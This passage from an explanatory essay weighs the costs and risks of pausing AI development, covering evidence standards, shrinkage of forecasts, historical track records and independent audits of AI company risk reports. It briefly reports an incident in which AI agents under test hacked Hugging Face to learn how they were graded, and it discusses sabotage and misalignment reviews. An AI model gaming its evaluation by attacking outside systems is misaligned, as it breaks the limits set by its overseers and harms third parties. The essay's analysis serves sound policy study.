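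If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a rule that sacrifices less value also brings the risk of catastrophe down to 8%. Under this rule, the company spends 7.5 months on safety before resuming development, and customers lose only 4.1% of five-year value. But if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because companies operate dangerous models for longer. In that case, reserving shares of computing power adds about 5 percentage points to the risk, and making companies do research with older models adds about 17.

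These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, while Gan mentions surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are 5–10%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan's service value also excludes the deaths that delaying new medicine would cause.

Adding those deaths would hardly matter if pacing worked as well as in the scenario. Even if AI would prevent every death, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by just 0.75 percentage points, and Gan's rule cuts it by 67. But suppose the real reduction were a hundredth as large, or 0.67 points. The delay would then cause more deaths than it prevented if AI were certain to end death, but it would easily be worthwhile if AI had a 30% chance of doing so and reached half the world. Doubt about the benefits therefore changes the answer only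 when pacing reduces the risk a little.

### How could a pause backfire?

All these calculations assume that a pause happens as planned. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could go wrong.

If one country stops developing AI, less careful companies or governments elsewhere may take the lead. An exemption for national security could also shift the work from civilian laboratories to military ones. An international agreement would reduce these risks, but some countries might cheat or accuse others of cheating. The AI Futures Project thinks that a pause in the United States alone would still slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to copy or steal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing has its own international dangers, since a country that expects a rival's AI to dominate it has a reason to attack before the rival finishes.

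A pause could also lead to a very sudden advance when it ends, if companies keep buying chips and finding better methods while they are not allowed to train larger models. Society would then have had no chance to get used to the intermediate systems. In Gan's scenario, however, a year's pause at the start reduces the risk by almost 5 points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company later spends less time at each dangerous level of ability. This result assumes that doubling the speed of an advance only doubles its danger per month. If danger rises faster than speed, catching up quickly could increase the total risk.

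A pause that comes too early may achieve little and make people less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork that does not reduce danger. Enforcing a strict global ban might require a level of surveillance that is itself a threat.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause voluntarily, using up its lead to make its system safer. Such a pause requires no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, so the pause could not last long.

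A government or international pause could last much longer, and might never end. Bostrom compares the situation to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but decides every minute to wait a little longer. A pause could also keep being extended without any weakness of will if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each successive group may prefer to wait.

The harm of a permanent ban depends on how likely the benefits are. People who lose superintelligence forever lose the whole expected benefit, but they keep the 40 years they would have had without it. For someone who is certain of 1,360 extra years, a 10% chance that a pause becomes permanent is as bad as 9.7 percentage points of catastrophe risk. For someone who gives those extra years a 1% chance, it is only as bad as 2.5 points.

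## Are claims about benefits and claims about risks held to the same standard?

Clancy's essay on the value of slightly faster growth led to an argument about pausing AI. In June 2026 Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, praised the essay and said a pause would mean many years of lost income, more people in absolute poverty, and deaths because medical advances came late. He allowed that a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances. But in a comment quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he said "the evidentiary bar for delaying technological development should obviously be pretty high". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected to counting the very long-term benefits of faster progress without counting its very long-term harms.

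Wiblin's objection matters because small gains look enormous when added up over a long period. Clancy's boost raises US income by 0.1% permanently, which over 1,000 years, ignoring growth, adds up to one year of national income. Extinction would destroy all income, so over the next 25 years it would destroy 25 years' worth. Someone who counts the boost over 1,000 years but extinction over only 25 would accept a 4% risk of extinction to get the boost. If they counted both over the same period, whether 25 years or 1,000, they would accept at most 0.1%. Clancy avoids this mistake in the simple calculation by counting only the 25 years that the average American will go on working.

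Barnett avoids the inconsistency by leaving the very long term out on both sides, since he thinks nobody can predict it well enough to guide action. He also favours a "presumption of liberty", which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. His reasons are that society-wide caution requires coercion and that he knows of no case in history where general caution about a momentous change clearly proved right. He thinks the evidence for pausing AI is weak, and the only support he can find for the idea that today's models merely pretend to be well behaved is that it is logically possible.

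Charlie Guthmann commented on the essay, "You can't claim cluelessness on the harms and then assume the benefits are guaranteed." This criticism is partly unfair, because Barnett claims ignorance only about the very distant future, and he judges the near-term risk of extinction to be very low. But he doesn't adjust his figure of nearly a billion deaths from a ten-year delay for the chance that AI would fail to prevent them.

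### Are the risk estimates too unreliable to use?

Krier doesn't say how high the standard should be. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, sets a standard that no current estimate of extinction risk meets. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. The second is to use a theory, such as the physics that connects an asteroid's size to the damage it would do, but no such theory covers AI. The third is to use personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

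Their main example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events, gave a median of 0.38%. The participants argued for months and could win prizes for persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

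A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't settle who is right. Suppose a forecaster is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%, even to one-in-a-million events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting this flaw reliably under a standard scoring rule would take about 100 million forecasts.

They conclude that governments should not use such numbers to justify restricting AI development. In a footnote, they call the burden of evidence asymmetric, since people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates. They therefore discuss why forecasts of the risk might be too high but not why the forecasts might be too low.

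The three tests are reasonable, but claims about the promised benefits fail them too. There are no past cases of superintelligence curing diseases, there is no theory of how much intelligence it would take to slow ageing, and Amodei calls his own forecasts guesses. A government that ignores a 3% risk of extinction because the number is a guess should also ignore estimates of the deaths a delay would cause, if they rest on a guess about what AI would cure.

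Aryeh Englander raised a similar problem in a reader reply on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that restrictions would increase it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed some of their views. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. In their response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now want urgent action on computer security, although they are not yet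 certain that AI will favour attackers.

So they accept that governments can act on incomplete evidence when a danger is specific and its early signs are visible. But they still think it's wrong to treat every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. They think the incidents support their prediction that warning signs would appear while agents were still too weak to do serious harm and too clumsy to hide their actions.

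### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but good evidence about its risks appears slowly. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but that acting on too little is also risky. A law might prevent a harm that was never likely, or fail to prevent a serious one.

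Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding firm evidence before regulating favours inaction. They compare this to the tobacco industry's calls for more research when doctors already had good reason to think that smoking caused cancer. Companies also control much of the evidence about AI, so a government that waits for evidence may depend on companies to provide it. Casper and his colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents and give outside researchers access.

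The argument is convincing for rules of this kind, which have few downsides if AI turns out to be safe. It supports a long pause much less strongly, because a pause could lead to many deaths if AI's benefits are real.

The same dilemma affects claims about benefits. Strong evidence that a drug slows human ageing would be unlikely before the 2040s, even if AI designed the drug in 2030. If people who favour caution counted only benefits proved in trials, they would rule out the largest benefit on offer in advance.

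### How much evidence does a decision need?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the amount of evidence a scientist needs before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People should want very strong evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison, but they can accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects on much weaker evidence.

Heather Douglas took the argument further in 2000, using studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours will raise more false alarms, while leaving them out will miss more real dangers. Douglas concluded that the consequences of both errors matter within the research as well as in the decisions people base on it.

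Applying the argument to AI gives a number for Krier's "pretty high" bar. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting. So if the delay were certain to prevent any coming catastrophe, the bar would be a 0.75% probability of catastrophe. The table shows how this bar changes if the delay is less likely to work or the benefits are less certain.

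| | Delay is certain to prevent a catastrophe | Delay has a one-in-ten chance of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| AI has a 30% chance of ending death, and treatment reaches half of those who need it | 0.11% | 1.1% |

The AI experts' median from the 2022 tournament, 3%, clears three of these four bars, while the superforecasters' median, 0.38%, clears only the lowest. Krier would be right to demand a lot of evidence for a delay that probably won't work and would hold up nearly certain benefits. The case for a high bar is much weaker if the delay would probably work and the benefits are doubtful. In either case, the person proposing the delay has to show both that the risk exists and that the delay would reduce it.

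Evidence should determine how likely we think an outcome is, and the consequences of being wrong should then determine how we act on that estimate. Someone who raises an estimate of catastrophe risk from 1% to 5% to be on the safe side, then multiplies it by 8.3 billion lives, has counted the severity of a catastrophe twice. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters do something like this, because one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Enthusiasts can make the same mistake if they assume that AI will cure cancer because the benefit would be so large.

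### Shrinkage

An honest estimate can still be too high. Suppose a new employee sells ten times as much as the average salesperson in her first week. She is probably good at the job but probably also got lucky, so a sensible manager would expect her to sell less in later weeks. This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves an uncertain estimate toward what was expected beforehand, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable.

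For a claim about how many times faster something will become, it makes sense to shrink on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling and a halving are equally large changes. If a listener expected no change before hearing the claim, the shrunk estimate is

(claimed speed-up)^w

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is V ÷ (V + E). V is the variance of what the listener thought possible beforehand, and E is the variance of the errors in claims of this kind. If such claims are usually twice as far from the truth as real speed-ups are from no change, E is four times V and the weight is 0.2.

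A claimed tenfold speed-up shrinks to 10^0.2, or 1.6-fold, with a weight of 0.2, and to 3.2-fold with a weight of 0.5. Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up in biology, so a listener who gives his forecast a weight of 0.2 would expect roughly 16 years of progress in ten years.

The true figure is equally likely to be above or below 1.6, but the average is higher because a small chance of a very large speed-up raises it. If the listener thought beforehand that there was about a two-thirds chance of a change of no more than roughly threefold in either direction, the average after hearing the claim is about 2.7. An expected-value calculation should use the average, which is one reason doubt reduces the expected value of large benefits by less than people might expect.

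#### Shrinking a claim about catastrophe

Claims about risk need the same treatment, but people disagree much more about what to expect before hearing them. Suppose a safety researcher claims that the risk of catastrophe is 20%. The table shows what a listener should believe after hearing this claim. The estimates are calculated using odds instead of percentages so that none can exceed 100%.

| What the listener expected beforehand | Weight of 0.2 | Weight of 0.5 |
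|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 14% |

Shrinkage can also raise an estimate. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Barnett's essay, guesses that the probability of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million. Nobody has shown that they can make such confident claims about AI accurately. A listener who started at 1% and gives Grilo's guess a weight of 0.2 should end up at about one in 1,000.

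People can be tempted to shrink only the claims they dislike. Suppose a company claims that superintelligence would double the 40 years that people have left, while a critic claims that it has a 20% chance of killing everyone. A listener had expected no change in lifespan and a 1% risk, and gives each claim a weight of 0.2. The claimed 40-year gain shrinks to about six years, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from 50% to 13%. The table uses the middle estimates for simplicity.

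| Which claims the listener shrinks | Acceptable-risk threshold | Estimated risk | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 20% | Yes |
| Only the benefit | 13% | 20% | No |
| Only the risk | 50% | 1.9% | Yes |
| Both | 13% | 1.9% | Yes |

Shrinking only the benefit gives the wrong answer for this listener, while shrinking only the risk gives the wrong answer for a listener who expected a 15% risk beforehand. The critic's claim would move the second listener's estimate to about 16%, which is below 50% but above 13%, so after shrinking both claims they should not want to build. Consistent shrinkage therefore doesn't favour either side by itself. It shows that much of the disagreement is about what to expect before hearing any particular claim.

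#### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler described a related problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose ten research programmes would each save a million lives, and the estimate for each is typically wrong by half a million in either direction. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.8 million. The estimates are no more likely to be too high than too low, but the highest is usually one that happened to be too high, so whoever chooses that programme will be disappointed.

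Promises about AI are selected several times. Companies talk about their most exciting project, investors fund the company with the most exciting forecast, and journalists report the boldest claim. Warnings are selected in a similar way, since a writer who imagines ten disasters will probably describe the one that seems most likely. But the total risk includes every way AI could cause a catastrophe, including ways nobody has thought of, so exaggerating one of them doesn't mean the total is too high. The same is true of the total benefit. Smith and Winkler correct for selection by shrinking every estimate before comparing them.

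### How often have promises and warnings come true?

Expectations about a claim should depend partly on how similar claims turned out. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester compared forecasts with results for about 2,000 public projects. Rail projects delivered about a third less benefit than planners forecast and cost about 40% more, so the ratio of benefits to costs was less than half of what the planners had promised. Road forecasts were much more accurate, with benefits falling only about 4% short. A general rule that promoters exaggerate benefits would be too harsh on the road planners, so it is better to compare AI's promised benefits with the most similar promises available.

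#### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is one of the most similar cases to AI in the benefits it promised. When President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome in June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected medical treatment to be completely transformed in perhaps 15 or 20 years.

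Ten years later, Nina Paynter and colleagues in Boston tested whether 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease could predict it in about 19,000 women, whom they had followed for 12 years. The variants did not improve the predictions once the researchers allowed for ordinary risk factors. Asking about family history worked better.

Genetics has since done a lot of good. Doctors use it to diagnose rare diseases and choose cancer drugs, and in 2023 regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease. But genetics did not transform the treatment of most diseases within 20 years. It improved medicine, as people had promised, but more slowly than they predicted, even though the technology advanced faster than almost anyone expected. The cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000.

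#### Warnings about technology

Some famous warnings were badly wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed many people that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, partly because farmers adopted better crops.

In *This time is always different* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson argues that opponents of big changes have often managed to block them in some region for a while, and that this has usually gone badly for the region. His main example is nuclear power. He accepts that each change probably carried some risk of a huge loss. But given this record, he wants concrete reasons to think AI is unusually dangerous before he would resist it, and he doesn't find the usual ones convincing.

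Commenters on Overcoming Bias made two good objections to Hanson's argument. When opponents of a change are right, they often stop it, so the changes people remember are disproportionately the ones that critics were wrong to fear. Hanson's evidence also comes from regions that blocked something while others went ahead, so it is less informative about a worldwide pause.

A review for the European Environment Agency suggests that false alarms are less common than critics of caution believe. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases described as false alarms about health or the environment and found only four that clearly were. In the others, the danger was real or scientists were still unsure about it. The agency's wider report covers warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol that governments ignored for decades. But the agency was looking for lessons about ignored warnings, so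 its report doesn't show what share of all warnings come true.

These records provide little evidence about extinction. If people had ignored a correct warning of human extinction, nobody would be here to record it. Every recorded warning of extinction must therefore be a false alarm or concern a danger that people avoided or that has not happened yet.

#### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on a set of difficult mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best score was 50%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

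The superforecasters were further off than the experts about AI progress, so there is less reason to trust their lower estimate of extinction risk. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that anyone using the tournament's estimates of that risk should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts'.

People who follow AI closely are still revising their forecasts upward. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says AI is already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He thinks this rules out economists' strongest claims that bottlenecks would prevent any such acceleration.

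Forecasters have often overestimated how quickly AI would change the world. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists and are often short of them. Epoch AI's early default forecast of 23% world economic growth in 2027 also looks wrong.

AI therefore resembles the Human Genome Project so far, in that the technology has improved faster than expected and the benefits have arrived more slowly. This record is a reason to be less skeptical of claims about what AI will be able to do and more skeptical of claims about how soon people will benefit. It gives less guidance about catastrophe. AI's rapid progress makes dangerous systems more likely to arrive soon, but whether they would escape human control is a separate question, and nobody has a track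 record of predicting the answer.

### Who checks the claims?

The table compares the evidence for the two kinds of claim.

| | Claims about large benefits | Claims about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes them | Developers, investors, and some economists and philosophers | Safety researchers, campaigners, and some developers |
| Their interests | Sales, share prices and light regulation | Research funding and standing among colleagues; for developers, a reputation for responsibility or rules that burden rivals |
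| Direct data | Drugs in trials, faster research, small gains in productivity | Agents that broke rules or attacked computers, but no catastrophe |
| Extrapolation | From designing molecules to curing most diseases and slowing ageing | From small incidents to permanent loss of control |
| What would count against them | AI drugs keep failing as often as others, trials stay slow, and productivity stays on trend | Much stronger agents stay under control in tests that would catch them if they didn't |
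| Independent checking | Regulators check each drug, but not the broad forecasts | Outsiders check some developers' claims that the risk is low |

Some people who make claims about AI's benefits have something to gain, and so do some who make claims about its risks. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work with others who share that belief. This could lead them to overestimate the benefits as well as the dangers, because both depend on how powerful AI becomes. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, considers young technologists too optimistic about the benefits, but accuses mainstream economists of tunnel vision.

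The direct data on risk have improved in the past year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has investigated the Hugging Face incident. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) describes that incident and similar behaviour across the industry. Barnett wrote in January that he saw no evidence that the good behaviour of current models was a deception. The incidents show that some agents will attack other people's computers to do well in a test, but not that an AI had a long-term plan to take control.

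#### An outside check on a claim about risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the chance that its models would cause a catastrophe. It divides its argument about misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, into eight claims and lists the argument's limitations. This makes the argument easier to criticise than most forecasts of doom or abundance. Anthropic now rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

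Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because of its models' limited abilities rather than its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They reviewed only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

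METR has often accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the argument for it. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that one model posed a very low risk of sabotage but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier report did not adequately support its claim that automated research carried very little risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

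These reviews check a company's claim that its current models are fairly safe, but they can't check a claim that superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, because nobody can inspect a superintelligence yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks even the narrower checks are premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify or refute. Whether METR criticizes a company's claim or agrees with it, its review therefore can't confirm an estimate of catastrophic risk or prove that stronger models will be safe.

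#### Has anyone checked the benefits in the same way?

METR has also done something close to an audit of a benefit claim. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI has sped up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

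Outside checking is useful here because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, but *wunan's Shortform* cites the trial as a reason to doubt Anthropic employees who said AI had doubled their productivity. Counting code can also mislead. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a company can write much more code without speeding up its research as much. If coding is half the work and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can only double the pace.

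In this case the company's public claim was slightly lower than METR's estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one important measure implied a factor of 1.97. Developers don't always exaggerate what AI can do, particularly when a high figure would also be evidence of danger.

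The audit has two weaknesses as a test of the case for speed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so other researchers can't check the result properly. Faster AI research also doesn't in itself benefit the public. It could bring cures sooner, but also dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats the result as a reason for alarm because progress is several months ahead of the timeline in the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario.

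Medicine has much stricter checks, but they apply to one product at a time. Regulators will see the trial data for zasocitinib themselves and decide whether the drug works, but they won't judge whether AI can fit a century of biology into ten years. Anthropic's risk report includes a section on the benefits of the company's work (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*), but METR's two reviews of the report covered the sections on misalignment and automated research.

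A similar audit of benefits could compare how many AI-designed drugs a company predicted would be in trials by now with how many are, and measure how much time AI saved at each step. People who favour building AI quickly have good reason to want such an audit, because evidence from an independent check deserves more weight than a company's word. Raising the weight of a tenfold claim from 0.2 to 0.5 doubles the shrunk estimate from 1.6-fold to 3.2-fold.

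### When are different standards fair?

Decisions that can't be reversed should require stronger evidence of safety than decisions that can. If a company wrongly releases an AI tool that it can withdraw, the harm can stop when somebody notices the mistake, but if it wrongly launches a superintelligence that takes control, nobody can correct the error.

A pause also does permanent harm, so by the same reasoning a government should need more evidence for a long pause than for a short one that ends automatically. Irreversibility affects only how much evidence a decision requires, not how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who has already counted the full loss from extinction and the option value of waiting should not demand an additional margin for irreversibility.

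Who bears the risk also matters. A drug company has to show regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, because patients would bear the harm if the company were wrong. By this standard, developers should have to provide evidence that superintelligence is safe and beneficial before exposing everyone to it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Barnett start instead from the principle that governments should justify restrictions on freedom. Both principles are reasonable, but they conflict here because building superintelligence would endanger other people, while banning it would restrict the people who want to build it. The presumption of liberty is strongest when people risk only their own lives.

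Claims about benefits and claims about risks can also reasonably require different kinds of evidence. Nobody can show a catastrophe in advance, but critics can fairly ask safety researchers what they would expect to see in weaker systems if they were right. Similarly, nobody can yet show a person who has lived to 150, but developers can say how many drugs should pass Phase 2 trials by 2030 if their forecasts are correct.

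Other differences are hard to defend. It is inconsistent to reject a 10% risk of catastrophe because it is only a guess while accepting a guess that AI will end ageing, or to dismiss every promised cure as hype while treating each alarming scenario as a forecast. It is also inconsistent to count one side's gains over centuries and the other side's losses over decades.

The present pace of AI development doesn't deserve special protection either. In 2006, Bostrom and Ord proposed a "reversal test", in which anyone who thinks a change in one direction would be bad should also consider a change in the opposite direction and, if that seems bad too, explain why the current position is about right. If governments had already halved the pace of frontier development, someone who followed Krier's rule would have to say whether it takes strong evidence to keep the limit or to remove it. In a comment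 on Barnett's essay, a user called titotal asks him how fast AI progress should be. The present speed depends largely on competition between companies and the supply of chips, and neither is a reason to think it is the best speed.
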